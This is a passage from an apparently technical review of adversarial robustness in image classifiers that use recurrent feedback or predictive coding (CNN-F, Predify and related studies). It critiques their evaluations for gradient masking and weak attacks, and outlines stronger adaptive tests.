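Most of the experiments used Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. Imagine a picture of a boot that an attacker has changed so that the first pass gives "sandal" a score of 5.0 and "boot" a score of 4.8. CNN-F then proceeds as follows:

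1. The first forward pass, with ordinary ReLU and max pooling, has produced the ten scores and a mask for each layer.
2. The feedback pass sends the scores down through the transposed weights and masks to produce g(k). It uses all ten scores instead of the winning label alone, so "boot" contributes almost as much as "sandal".
3. The features move part of the way towards this reconstruction: h ← h + η(g(k) − h).
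4. The new features go up through AdaReLU and AdaPool, which compare them with the feedback. This gives new scores and new masks for the next iteration.

The step size η sets how far the features move toward the reconstruction. With η = 1, the reconstruction replaces the features, and the image influences later passes only through the scores and masks it has already produced. A smaller η keeps more of the image, including more of the perturbation.

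Suppose a feature is 1.0 in the clean picture, the attack lowers it to 0.4, and the feedback reconstructs it as 0.9. With η = 0.1, one iteration raises the feature to 0.45. A second raises it to 0.495 if the reconstruction has not changed. Together, the two iterations close 19% of the gap between the attacked value and the reconstruction.

This correction works only if the attack leaves "boot" with a high score. If the first pass had given "sandal" 9 and "boot" 1, the reconstruction would be mostly sandal and the loop would move the features further in the wrong direction.

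### Training

Huang and colleagues define three losses and compute each of them at every iteration t:

- The cross-entropy loss, −log p(y | ĥₜ, ẑₜ), trains the network to classify.
- The reconstruction loss, ‖h − ĥₜ‖², trains the feedback to reproduce the features.
- The latent likelihood loss, −log p(ẑₜ | ŷₜ), trains the generator to make the inferred masks probable for the predicted label.

In their main Fashion-MNIST experiments with ordinary training, they gave the first loss a weight of 1, the second 0.1 and the third 0, so the model they tested did not use the latent likelihood loss. They report that changing these weights made little difference to robustness.

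Adversarial training of CNN-F used both clean and attacked images. The reconstruction target for an attacked image was its clean version, which trained the feedback directly to remove perturbations of the kind PGD produces. This goes beyond the original idea of an internal model of natural images, and it requires attacks during training, as ordinary adversarial training does.

### Fashion-MNIST without adversarial training

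Huang and colleagues first compared a small CNN, with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, with a CNN-F of the same shape trained with five iterations of the feedback loop. Neither was trained on adversarial images. They attacked both networks with FGSM and 40-step PGD. The table gives accuracy in per cent for attacks computed through the whole loop, with budgets on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

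| Budget | CNN, FGSM | CNN-F, FGSM | CNN, PGD | CNN-F, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 91.1 | 81.2 | 91.1 | 81.2 |
| 0.025 | 54.6 | 71.5 | 39.3 | 69.8 |
| 0.05 | 36.6 | 64.6 | 6.0 | 57.7 |
| 0.075 | 26.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 | 44.9 |
| 0.1 | 20.4 | 53.7 | 0.0 | 33.8 |

Under PGD with a budget of 0.1, the CNN classifies none of the test images correctly, while CNN-F classifies a third of them correctly. An effect this large without adversarial training would matter, even though CNN-F loses ten points of accuracy on clean images. In the table, PGD lowers accuracy more than FGSM does, and larger budgets lower it more than small ones, so two of the usual signs of gradient masking are absent.

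But Huang and colleagues found that a simpler attack worked better. They computed the perturbation on the first forward pass alone, as if the network had no feedback, then showed the perturbed image to the full CNN-F. The table therefore overstates CNN-F's robustness even by their own tests, although CNN-F still did considerably better than the CNN in their main results, which used the simpler attack.

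Huang and colleagues also varied the number of iterations. Networks trained with more iterations did better under attack, and a network trained with five did better when it ran more at test time, especially at larger attack budgets. They concluded that recurrent feedback is crucial for recognising challenging images.

This conclusion is doubtful because the attack targeted only the first pass. It is a white-box attack if CNN-F answers after that pass, but only a transfer attack if CNN-F answers after five iterations. Accuracy could therefore rise with the number of iterations simply because the output is further from the computation that the attacker targeted. In the two-number loop from the introduction, the same mistake made a threefold reduction in the attacker's effect look almost eightfold. To measure what extra iterations contribute, a tester would have to compute a new attack for each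 number of iterations.

### Adversarial training on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10

Huang and colleagues also compared the networks after adversarial training, which kept the baseline CNN's accuracy from falling to zero. When both networks were trained on FGSM images, CNN-F resisted PGD better than the CNN. When both were trained with PGD at a budget of 0.3 and then attacked with larger budgets, CNN-F again lost less accuracy.

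For their final comparison, they used a larger network on Fashion-MNIST and, on CIFAR-10, a 40-layer Wide ResNet, a common design in which extra connections skip over layers. They trained with seven-step PGD and tested with several attacks:

- PGD on the first pass, labelled "first".
- PGD through the whole unrolled loop, labelled "e2e" for end-to-end.
- SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), again in a "first" and an "e2e" version.
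- A transfer attack, which uses adversarial images computed on a different network.

SPSA estimates a gradient without differentiating the network. The attacker picks a random vector v whose entries are 1 or −1, evaluates the loss L at two nearby images, and computes

gradient estimate = v · (L(x + cv) − L(x − cv)) / 2c

for a small number c, then averages over many choices of v. A non-differentiable operation inside the network does not stop this method, but the estimate is noisy, and an image has thousands of pixel values.

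Huang and colleagues then took the lowest accuracy across the attacks. On Fashion-MNIST at a budget of 0.1, it was 77.09% for the CNN and 78.34% for CNN-F. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it was 42.31% for the CNN and 48.90% for CNN-F. Both CNN-F figures use the output of the last iteration.

The gain on Fashion-MNIST is only 1.25 points, so adversarial training had closed most of the gap that the ordinary networks showed. The 6.59-point gain on CIFAR-10 is more interesting, and it does not depend entirely on one lucky setting. Huang and colleagues report ten variants of CNN-F on CIFAR-10, and each variant's lowest accuracy across the attacks is between 44.60% and 48.90%, which is above the CNN's figure in every case. It is unclear how much of this lead would survive a better attack.

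### Why the attack on the whole loop should have been stronger

An attacker who targets the whole loop can use every perturbation available to one who targets only the first pass. An ideal end-to-end attack would test all of them against the final answer, so it would find at least as many adversarial examples as a first-pass attack. If an actual end-to-end attack finds fewer, its search has failed to find some that exist.

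The failure is often large. The table shows four of the CIFAR-10 variants. They differ in how deep in the network the reconstructed layer is, and in whether CNN-F's prediction comes from its last output or from an average over iterations.

| Reconstructed layer and output | PGD, first pass | PGD, whole loop | SPSA, first pass | SPSA, whole loop | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third block, last | 46.03% | 60.48% | 68.43% | 64.14% | 65.01% |
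| Fifth block, last | 48.90% | 49.35% | 68.75% | 51.46% | 66.19% |
| Third block, average | 45.61% | 67.44% | 68.75% | 70.15% | 64.85% |
| Fifth block, average | 48.72% | 55.02% | 71.56% | 58.83% | 67.09% |

In the third row, accuracy is 67.44% under a PGD attack with access to the whole network and 45.61% under one that ignores the feedback. Even the transfer attack lowers accuracy more than whole-network PGD in that row, which is a standard warning sign of gradient masking.

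Huang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and give two reasons for it. AdaReLU and AdaPool are non-differentiable, so the attacker has to approximate their gradients with BPDA. Unrolling the loop also makes the network several times deeper.

The adaptive units are the more convincing reason. For a unit with f = 3, AdaReLU outputs 3 if g is 0.1 and 0 if g is −0.1, so an attacker could switch the unit off with a small change to the feedback. But the derivative with respect to g is zero on both sides of the jump, so the ordinary gradient does not reflect this effect.

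Depth alone is a weaker reason. The small Fashion-MNIST network has four layers of weights, so one forward pass followed by five iterations, each going down and back up, gives 4 + 5 × 8 = 44 layers. That is about as deep as the Wide ResNet the team attacked with PGD on CIFAR-10, although its skip connections help gradients pass through.

SPSA serves as a check because it needs no gradients from the network. In the variant with the headline result (fifth block, last output), accuracy is 68.75% when SPSA targets the first pass and 51.46% when it targets the whole loop, a drop of 17 points. Targeting the whole loop makes SPSA stronger in nine of the ten variants, by varying amounts. It makes PGD slightly weaker, probably because the approximate gradients through the loop are poor.

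Comparing the two methods on the same target supports this. On the first pass, PGD lowers the headline variant's accuracy by about 20 points more than SPSA does. Through the whole loop, it lowers accuracy by only two points more. A better gradient might not recover the whole difference between these two margins, but recovering about 40% of it would erase CNN-F's lead over the CNN.

Huang and colleagues suggest that when an attacker cannot see the intermediate outputs, a defender may prefer a variant with higher end-to-end accuracy. One such variant gives more weight to clean images in training. With the averaged output, its accuracy is 68.76% under end-to-end PGD but only 44.60% under the first-pass attack. Choosing a variant this way favors the network with the most misleading gradients, and an attacker who obtained the weights could use the more effective first-pass attack.

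### What the lowest score leaves out

Huang and colleagues calculate the lowest accuracy over several attacks by averaging accuracy under each attack and taking the lowest average. This is weaker than a worst-case measure, which would count an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under every attack.

The difference could be large here. In the headline variant, 48.90% of images survive first-pass PGD and 49.35% survive whole-loop PGD. If both attacks fool the same images as far as possible, 48.90% survive both. If they fool different images as far as possible, the share that survives both is only

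48.90 + 49.35 − 78.68 = 19.57%

where 78.68% is the accuracy on clean images. (This supposes that no image is wrong when clean but right under attack.) The true figure for these two attacks lies somewhere between those limits. The plain CNN has no loop, so first-pass PGD and end-to-end PGD are the same attack, and its 42.31% conceals no such gap. Taking the lowest average therefore favours CNN-F.

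Huang and colleagues specify 40 PGD steps for the tests with ordinary training, but for the final comparison they do not give the number of test-time steps, the number of random restarts or the SPSA settings. A short PGD run may fool a plain CNN but fail against a network whose gradients are hard to follow, which makes that network look robust. SPSA's strength depends heavily on how many random vectors the attacker averages.

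### Feedback or training?

Even if the 6.59-point difference were real, the feedback loop might not be its cause, because CNN-F also differs from the CNN in its adaptive units and reconstruction loss.

The reconstruction loss could improve the first forward pass by itself, because the feedback uses the classifier's own weights. In the earlier toy classifier, the weights are (1, 3) and the second feature is always zero in natural images. Feedback through these weights turns a score of s into the features (s, 3s). A clean image with features (1, 0) has a score of 1, so its reconstruction is (1, 3) and the squared error is 9. Training can remove this error by shrinking the second weight to zero, which leaves the clean score unchanged. The largest score shift an attacker can cause then falls from 3.16ε to 1.00ε, even with the feedback loop switched off.

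*Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback* (2020) was accepted by NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. In the published reviews, one referee asked for a control using feedforward networks with analogous losses, to rule out that extra constraints in training explained the results. The team replied that the adaptive units and generative losses act on feedback signals and so have no feedforward counterpart.

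That is true of the adaptive units but hardly of the reconstruction loss, because a tester could attach the same generator to a CNN during training and discard it afterwards. The team's appendix lists a reconstruction loss for both networks in the ordinary Fashion-MNIST experiment, which seems inconsistent with the reply, and there is no explanation of what the plain CNN reconstructs. The team gave both networks the same instance normalisation, which another referee had asked about.

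Another control would take even less compute: switching off the trained CNN-F's feedback loop, attacking the first pass, and recording that pass's answers. If the first pass already scored close to 48.90% on CIFAR-10, most of the gain would come from training.

The small step size is another reason to want this control. On CIFAR-10, CNN-F used η = 0.1 and two iterations, according to the main description, though an ablation repeats the same figures but lists one iteration. As in the example above, two steps move the features at the reconstructed layer only about a fifth of the way to a fixed reconstruction. Feedback could still contribute, because a small movement can change the answer near a decision boundary.

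Huang and colleagues offer some direct evidence that feedback moves perturbed images back towards the originals. They drew a plane through a Fashion-MNIST image along two principal components and plotted arrows showing how feedback moved other points in that plane. The arrows crossed decision boundaries towards the original image. The paper also gives examples in which CNN-F misclassified a PGD image at first and corrected the error in the next iteration.

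These pictures fit the pull-back hypothesis, but principal components are directions in which images vary a lot, and an attacker may choose quite different directions. A NeurIPS referee found the restoration experiments very difficult to interpret and asked for a version that could prove the claim false.

The evidence that CNN-F is more brain-like is also mixed. Huang and colleagues added feedback to VGG-16, a standard CNN, and used each network's activity to predict recordings from 88 sites in V4 and 168 in IT in monkeys viewing 2,760 images. They first reported that feedback improved the predictions in both areas but lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, by 4.43 points. A referee noticed that their scores for VGG-16 differed from the public ones. In the corrected comparison, CNN-F did better only in IT, and plain VGG-16 did better in V4. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer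 wrote that the original evaluation appeared flawed and asked for the claims to be changed accordingly, but recommended acceptance because the idea was new.

### What an adaptive test would include

Another referee asked whether an attack could be designed specifically for CNN-F. Many of the components for one already exist. In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) broke earlier adaptive attacks into reusable parts and built a tool that searches for effective combinations. On ten of the 24 defences they tested, the tool found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and on the rest it was about as strong or slightly stronger.

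Two of these parts, BPDA and layer removal, correspond to the attacks on CNN-F. Layer removal deletes an operation whose input and output have the same size, and attacking CNN-F's first pass amounts to deleting its feedback loop. In both cases, the tool creates the perturbation on a simplified network and checks it on the original. It also runs several attacks in sequence on each image and keeps the first success, which gives the worst-case count that CNN-F's evaluation lacks.

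The simplest way to improve the attack on CNN-F would be to start the end-to-end attack from the perturbation that the first-pass attack found, and to keep the better of the two results for each image. The combined attack could then never be weaker than the first-pass attack. This would take almost no extra computation, but it would not fix the gradients.

To fix them, an attacker would need a smooth substitute for the switch in AdaReLU. One candidate is

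s · ReLU(f) + (1 − s) · ReLU(−f), with s = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/τ))

where a small τ makes the function almost identical to AdaReLU and a large τ makes it smoother. For f = 3, g = 0.1 and τ = 1, its derivative with respect to g is about 0.75, compared with zero for the real unit. The attacker now has a signal that lowering the feedback would lower the output. AdaPool would need similar treatment. The forward pass would still use the real units, so any success would count against the real CNN-F.

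Yao and colleagues also search over loss functions, and an attack on CNN-F needs specific ones here too. An attacker could add up the losses at all iterations, so that a later pass would be less likely to undo a wrong answer. Many defences rely on some property that separates natural images from adversarial ones, and an attacker can target that property directly. In CNN-F the property is self-consistency, so the attacker could look for a perturbation that brings the internal features of the boot close to those of a real sandal. The feedback would then generate a sandal that closely matches the features, which would reinforce the wrong label.

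Tramèr and colleagues warn that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they studied, and Yao and colleagues leave the invention of new attacks to people. So a tester would also have to check that the attack has converged, by adding steps and restarts until accuracy stops falling, raising the perturbation budget until accuracy reaches zero, and giving SPSA enough queries to show whether whole-loop PGD still misses easy successes. The tester should attack the plain CNN with the same amount of computation.

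## Predify: predictive coding added to pretrained networks

CNN-F's classifier and feedback share weights, so it is hard to separate the effect of the feedback from that of the training. *Predify* (Choksi, Mozafari and colleagues, 2021) avoided this problem by adding separate feedback connections to two pretrained image classifiers and leaving the classifiers' own weights unchanged. Switching the feedback off restores the original network exactly, so each network can be compared with and without feedback.

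The paper's software package, also called Predify, adds the same kind of feedback to other convolutional networks with a few lines of code.

### Predictive coding as theory and algorithm

The feedback follows predictive coding, a theory of the brain that Rao and Ballard introduced in 1999. According to the theory, each level of the visual hierarchy predicts the activity of the level below. The prediction error, which is the difference between the predicted and actual activity, travels up and corrects the higher level. Perception consists of repeating this exchange until the predictions account for the input.

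Let eₙ be the activity of layer n, and dₙ the prediction of that activity sent down by layer n+1. Each layer therefore receives one prediction, dₙ, and makes another, dₙ₋₁. Its activity affects two errors:

E = a‖eₙ₋₁ − dₙ₋₁‖² + b‖eₙ − dₙ‖²

The constants a and b weight the two errors. In gradient descent on E, the first error moves eₙ towards the activity that would best predict the layer below, and the second moves it towards the prediction from above. These two changes should roughly agree on a clean image but may conflict on an attacked one, because the layer below contains the perturbation and the prediction from above may not.

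In this scheme, only the error travels upwards. Critics often object that feedforward activity in the brain is too dominant for this to be accurate. Choksi and colleagues added an ordinary feedforward signal to the model, which weakens the objection and, in their experience, also made training more stable.

They also re-examined a predictive coding network that Wen and colleagues published in 2018. Its reported rise in accuracy, from about 60% to over 70% with more feedback cycles, came from comparing seven separate networks, each tested only after the number of cycles used in its training. When Choksi and colleagues ran one such network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, it performed at chance in the early cycles and its total prediction error grew over time, contrary to the theory. The feedforward baseline was also poorly tuned. Better training settings raised its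 accuracy from about 60% to 70%, and extra normalisation layers brought it to an average of 72%, level with the recurrent network.

### The four terms of the update

Predify begins with an ordinary forward pass. At each time step after that, it updates the layers from the bottom up:

eₙ(t+1) = β·F(eₙ₋₁(t+1)) + λ·dₙ(t) + (1 − β − λ)·eₙ(t) − α·∇Rₙ₋₁(t)

The terms are:

- The feedforward drive, β·F(eₙ₋₁), where F stands for the classifier's original layers. It carries information up from the image, which stays fixed throughout.
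- The feedback, λ·dₙ, which pulls the layer towards the prediction from above.
- The memory, (1 − β − λ)·eₙ, which keeps part of the layer's previous activity.
- The error correction, −α·∇Rₙ₋₁. Here R is the mean squared error of the layer's own prediction of the layer below, and ∇R is its gradient with respect to eₙ.

Neurons could not plausibly compute that gradient directly, but Choksi and colleagues point out that computing it is mathematically equivalent to sending the errors up through the transposed feedback weights, as other versions of predictive coding do.

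They added this loop to VGG16, which has five blocks of layers, and to EfficientNetB0, a newer and more accurate network, which they divided into eight. Both networks had already learned to classify ImageNet photographs, and their weights stayed frozen. Choksi and colleagues then trained only the feedback weights, to minimise

Σ ‖eₙ − dₙ‖²

after a single forward pass. This training used clean images without labels, and involved no noise, no attacks and no repeated time steps. It took seven to eight hours on one graphics processor. Any ability to remove noise or perturbations must therefore come from running the loop, because nobody trained the network to do it.

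### One unit at the preset values

For most experiments, Choksi and colleagues set β to 0.8, λ to 0.1 and α to 0.01, which leaves a weight of 0.1 for the memory.

Suppose the unit's activity would be 1.0 on the clean image, but noise raises its feedforward drive to 1.4. The layer above keeps predicting 1.0. Without the error term, the first two steps give

e(1) = 0.8 × 1.4 + 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 1.4 = 1.36

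e(2) = 0.8 × 1.4 + 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 1.36 = 1.356

The unit settles at 1.22 / 0.9, or about 1.356. The loop closes λ/(β + λ) of the gap between 1.4 and 1.0, which is one ninth here, and almost all of the change happens in the first step. The memory term affects only how fast the unit settles. With the software package's default values, β = λ = 0.3, the loop would close half of the gap.

In a real network, the layers below the unit also receive feedback, so the unit's drive falls too. In a chain of four such units, where each passes its activity on unchanged and receives a fixed prediction of 1.0, each unit keeps eight ninths of the deviation that reaches it. The fourth unit therefore settles at about 1.25, and the chain closes 38% of the gap.

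The noise also shifts the predictions, because it reaches the higher layers that produce them. If the prediction contains half of a unit's remaining deviation, the unit settles at 1.376, which closes only 6% of the gap. If it contains all of the deviation, feedback has no effect. If an attack has changed the higher layers so that they predict 1.8, the unit settles at 1.44, further from the clean value than before. The loop therefore helps only to the extent that the feedback weights, which were trained on clean images alone, fail to reproduce the perturbation.

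The error term works against the feedback in this example because it adjusts the unit to predict the layer below more accurately, and that layer contains the noise.

### Gains on random noise and other corruptions

Choksi and colleagues added Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the ImageNet validation images. The table gives accuracy in per cent before the loop starts (step 0) and after 15 steps.

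| Noise σ | VGG16, step 0 | VGG16, step 15 | EfficientNetB0, step 0 | EfficientNetB0, step 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 71.63 | 71.47 | 77.29 | 75.35 |
| 0.50 | 35.61 | 38.59 | 57.66 | 56.24 |
| 0.75 | 16.69 | 18.46 | 37.11 | 41.05 |
| 1.00 | 5.59 | 7.05 | 17.03 | 23.59 |

The largest gain is 6.56 points, for EfficientNetB0 under the heaviest noise. VGG16 gains between 1.5 and 3 points at each noise level and loses almost nothing on clean images. EfficientNetB0 loses 1.94 points on clean images and 1.42 points at σ = 0.5, so at a fixed strength the loop only helps this network when the noise is heavy.

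To test whether the feedback loop moves activity back towards the clean image, Choksi and colleagues compared each network's internal responses to clean and noisy versions of the same image. The responses became more similar over time in every block of both networks. At σ = 1, the squared error between the reconstructed image and the clean one also fell, by about 6% in VGG16 but by less than 1% in EfficientNetB0, the network that gained more accuracy. EfficientNetB0's reconstruction improved just as much on clean images, so the changes inside the network are a more likely explanation for its accuracy gain than a cleaner reconstruction.

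On ImageNet-C, a benchmark with 19 types of corruption at five severities, the preset values reduced errors for several kinds of random noise but did not reduce the average error over all types. Choksi and colleagues then tuned the values on images with Gaussian noise, using 2,000 images for VGG16 and 4,050 for EfficientNetB0, and this lowered the average error for both networks. The loop also helped a version of EfficientNetB0 that was already robust to these corruptions. For ResNets, the researchers could gain robustness to each type of noise by tuning for it separately, but they struggled to find one setting that worked for all types.

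The tuned results are weaker evidence than the results with preset values because tuning gave the feedback network some information about noise that the feedforward network never received. A fairer control would tune a few of the feedforward network's parameters on the same noisy images.

### Attacks on the Predify networks

A network that is robust to random noise may still be vulnerable to attack. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 pixel values, so random noise typically puts only about 1/388 of its length along any one direction, while an attacker can put the whole perturbation along the most damaging direction. The attack results in *Predify* therefore need to be considered separately from the noise results.

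Choksi and colleagues ran three attacks. The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats FGSM in small steps, like PGD without the random start. HopSkipJump uses only the network's predictions, not its gradients.

| Attack | Norm | Networks | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | L∞ | Both | 1,000 |
| PGD with random start | L2 | EfficientNetB0 | 1,000 |
| HopSkipJump | L∞ | EfficientNetB0 | 100 |

All the attacks were targeted, and each image had the same target class at every time step. For each attack, Choksi and colleagues plotted the success rate over time relative to step 0. They chose budgets near the point where the success rate rises most steeply and a small improvement is easiest to see.

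Attack success rates tended to fall as the loop ran, for both networks and all three attacks, with some reversals at particular budgets. Over the full range of budgets, the curves shifted only slightly, so the attacker needed a slightly larger perturbation to succeed as often. This is about what we would expect from the single unit, since if the loop leaves eight ninths of a perturbation in place, the attacker can compensate with one 12.5% larger. Choksi and colleagues acknowledge that their networks remain far from the best defences, and attribute this to their decision not to use adversarial training or tune the loop for each attack.

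Choksi and colleagues do not state whether they took gradients through all the time steps of the feedback loop. If they used only the first pass, the later steps were tested only against a transfer attack, as in CNN-F's test of extra iterations. A related study from the same group, which used the same attack software, did unroll the loop, so this study may have too.

HopSkipJump provides a partial check for gradient masking because it queries the complete network, including the loop, so misleading gradients cannot stop it. Its success rate also tended to fall, which suggests that gradient masking does not explain the whole effect. But the test used only 100 images, so each image accounts for one percentage point of the success rate, and it covered only one of the two networks.

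Two choices in the design also favour the defence. Choksi and colleagues tested only images that the network classified correctly at every time step, to keep changes in ordinary accuracy out of the comparison. This is reasonable, but it excludes every image that the loop causes the network to misclassify. The attacks were also targeted, so an attack that produces a wrong answer counts as a failure unless it is the answer the attacker chose. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so an attacker who would accept any error has a much easier task. The results can't be compared directly with RobustBench because they are changes in attack success, not robust accuracies.

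The tests were limited partly because they took a long time to run. The corruption and attack experiments took 15 to 20 hours for EfficientNetB0 on one graphics processor, depending on the number of time steps, and three to four times as long for VGG16.

### When networks come to rely on feedback

The preset loop helped EfficientNetB0 under heavy noise and hurt it on clean images, so the best amount of feedback seems to depend on the input. Alamia, Choksi and colleagues tested this in *On the role of feedback in visual processing* (2021) by letting an optimiser set the amount. They published a journal version, *On the role of feedback in image recognition under noise and adversarial attacks*, in 2022.

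They used the same four-term update in three networks: a small one with three convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, and EfficientNetB0 on ImageNet. They trained the feedforward and feedback weights on clean images, froze them, and then trained only the coefficients of the four terms to classify noisy images, separately for each type and level of noise.

The optimiser gave more weight to feedback as the noise increased. In the two deeper networks, this weight was largest in the first or second block and close to zero near the top. This makes sense if expectations about the object are most useful for cleaning up edges and textures.

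Optimising one set of coefficients shared by all the blocks of ResNet18 gave a consistent but marginal gain. Optimising separate coefficients for each block improved accuracy under the strongest corruptions by about 6% on average in ResNet18, and by more than 20% for Gaussian noise in EfficientNetB0.

Alamia and colleagues also compared the small network with feedforward networks that had larger filters, more features or more layers. The networks with predictive coding did better at every type and level of noise, so extra parameters alone do not explain the advantage. The comparison was still unequal, because the feedforward networks had trained only on clean images, while the optimiser had set the feedback coefficients for the noise used in the test. Because the optimiser set these coefficients, the experiment also does not show that a network can detect noise and increase its own feedback.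 Alamia and colleagues suggest that attention might do this in the brain.

Their attack experiment was much smaller, covering only the three-layer network with coefficients set by hand. They ran targeted L∞ attacks (PGD with a random start, and BIM) and recorded the median perturbation needed to fool each version of the network. They first unrolled the loop for ten time steps, so here the attacker knew about the predictive coding stage.

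| Version of the network | Coefficients | Result under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward only | Drive 1 | Baseline |
| With feedback | Drive, feedback and memory 0.33 each; or drive 0.3, feedback 0.5, memory 0.2 | Needs larger perturbations |
| With error correction, no feedback | Drive 1, error correction 1 or 2 | About the same as the baseline |
| With feedback and error correction | As for feedback, plus error correction 1 | Slightly less robust than with feedback alone |

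The feedback here is far stronger than in Predify's preset. By the single-unit formula, these coefficients would close 50% or about 63% of the gap to a fixed prediction, compared with 11% for the preset.

Error correction helped with noise but not with attacks. When the optimiser tuned the small network for noise, it increased the weight on error correction as the noise grew. Under attack, error correction gave no benefit on its own and made networks with feedback slightly less robust. Alamia and colleagues think this is because the prediction errors emphasise the perturbation, which the feedback never learned to account for. Error correction, which is half of the predictive coding algorithm, may therefore be useless or harmful against an attacker.

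Some of the extra robustness in the versions with feedback could be gradient masking. Alamia and colleagues unrolled all versions for ten steps to keep their depth constant, but the gradients are still not equally easy to follow. The gradient of the final answer passes through the feedforward version once, because each step repeats the same computation from scratch, but it passes back through all ten steps in the versions with feedback. However, the versions with error correction but no feedback are also recurrent, and they were no harder to fool than the baseline, so recurrence alone did not produce the effect. Running HopSkipJump on these networks, which are small enough to test thoroughly, would help to separate real robustness from masking.

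### A predictive coding network in front of a classifier

Predictive coding can also serve as a separate filter. Ganjidoost and Orchard (2024), in *Protecting Feed-Forward Networks from Adversarial Attacks Using Predictive Coding*, placed a predictive coding network in front of an ordinary, unmodified classifier. Unlike with Predify, the defender doesn't need to know how the classifier works.

The filter first holds its input layer fixed at the attacked image and runs until its activity settles. It then releases the input layer, so that the pixels can change, and runs again. The network's energy, which is proportional to the sum of its squared prediction errors, falls as the image moves towards something the network can predict well. The classifier then receives the altered image.

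Ganjidoost and Orchard created the adversarial images by attacking the classifier alone. The attacks used no information about the predictive coding stage, so every test of the combined system was a transfer attack.

They used FGSM, BIM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small change that produces a chosen wrong label. The table gives the share of attacked images that a convolutional classifier got wrong before and after filtering. It separates the images by whether the predictive coding network could classify the clean version correctly. "Other three" is the average for FGSM, BIM and PGD.

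| Dataset | Clean image, as classified by the filter | Attack | Errors before filter | Errors after filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Right | Carlini–Wagner | 73.95% | 11.60% |
| MNIST | Right | Other three | 22.41% | 16.46% |
| MNIST | Wrong | Carlini–Wagner | 87.66% | 37.76% |
| MNIST | Wrong | Other three | 37.12% | 37.24% |
| CIFAR-10 | Right | Carlini–Wagner | 99.96% | 17.48% |
| CIFAR-10 | Right | Other three | 76.13% | 53.23% |
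| CIFAR-10 | Wrong | Carlini–Wagner | 100.00% | 8.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wrong | Other three | 78.07% | 59.80% |

Ganjidoost and Orchard report improvements in robustness of about 82% on MNIST and 65% on CIFAR-10. These figures match their averages for successful Carlini–Wagner attacks on images that the filter could classify. The filter itself classifies only 22.59% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The protection is much weaker against the other three attacks, and Ganjidoost and Orchard list the reason as an open question.

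A likely explanation is that the Carlini–Wagner attack makes only small changes, so its images tend to lie just across the classifier's decision boundary, where almost any disturbance could push them back. The CIFAR-10 results fit this explanation because the filter could undo the attack without recognising the object. Among images that the filter misclassified when clean, it also misclassified 95% of the Carlini–Wagner versions, yet passing those versions through the filter reduced the classifier's errors from 100% to 8%. Gaussian blur, which uses no information about objects, also restored some accuracy, though less on average than the filter.

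Ganjidoost and Orchard describe how the filter can fail when an attack pushes an image across the filter's own boundary between classes. The filter then moves the image further towards the wrong class. In their tests this happened only by accident, but an attacker who knew about the filter could try to cause it deliberately.

Athalye and colleagues broke PixelDefend, a similar filter, by attacking the complete system with BPDA. The same method would apply here. Because this filter changes the image only moderately, the attack could replace it with the identity function when computing gradients.

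## Feedback with and without neural noise: a parameter-matched comparison

Predify's networks had learned to classify before feedback was added, so switching the feedback off restored a working classifier. A network trained with feedback from the start has no such earlier version, so researchers have to train a second network without feedback. The reliability of the comparison then depends on how closely the two networks match in other respects.

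Networks with and without feedback are often poorly matched. Many studies compare a feedforward network with one that has both lateral and top-down connections, so either kind could explain a gain. The extra connections also add parameters, and larger networks tend to do better whatever their wiring. If researchers train only one copy of each design, the difference may also be due to chance, because copies that start from different random weights reach different accuracies.

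### Lateral and top-down connections on noisy digits

In *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks*, Spoerer, McClure and Kriegeskorte (2017) made an early attempt to separate the effects of lateral and top-down connections. They built small networks with two convolutional layers, added either type of connection, both or neither, and ran the recurrent versions for four time steps. As controls, they trained two larger feedforward networks, one with twice as many features per layer and one with 5 × 5 filters instead of 3 × 3.

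The table gives the percentage of digits each network got wrong in the two hardest single-digit tests. In the debris test, 50 fragments of other digits covered the target. In the noise test, the noise had twice the standard deviation of the image.

| Network | Parameters | Errors, heavy debris | Errors, strong Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 9,898 | 75.63% | 39.04% |
| Feedforward, more features | 38,218 | 68.49% | 35.15% |
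| Feedforward, larger filters | 26,794 | 29.58% | 17.44% |
| Lateral | 28,330 | 11.13% | 11.51% |
| Top-down | 19,114 | 17.01% | 8.69% |
| Lateral and top-down | 37,546 | 9.32% | 8.85% |

Lateral connections helped more with debris, and top-down connections helped more with noise. The number of parameters doesn't explain the second result, since only the smallest network has fewer than the top-down network. Spoerer and colleagues had expected no particular benefit from recurrence under Gaussian noise, because the best linear filter for a fixed feature is still the best when independent noise is added.

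Larger filters alone removed more than half of the basic network's errors in both tests. Recurrence may therefore help partly by letting each unit draw on a larger area of the image, since each unit also receives input from its neighbours. The feedforward network with larger filters did better than the top-down network at naming four or five overlapping digits.

Spoerer and colleagues trained each network only once, reasoning that repeats were redundant because copies of a network converge on very similar performance. Their statistical test treats only the choice of images as random, so it can show a difference between two particular trained networks but not between their designs. They did not test any of the networks with an adversarial attack.

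Later work makes size look more important. In *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino (2025) compared fifteen networks on photographs of objects that had been occluded, partly deleted, cluttered or scrambled. The networks included deeper feedforward ones with roughly as many parameters as the recurrent ones. Accuracy rose with size, and the type of connection seemed to make no difference, even on the hardest images.

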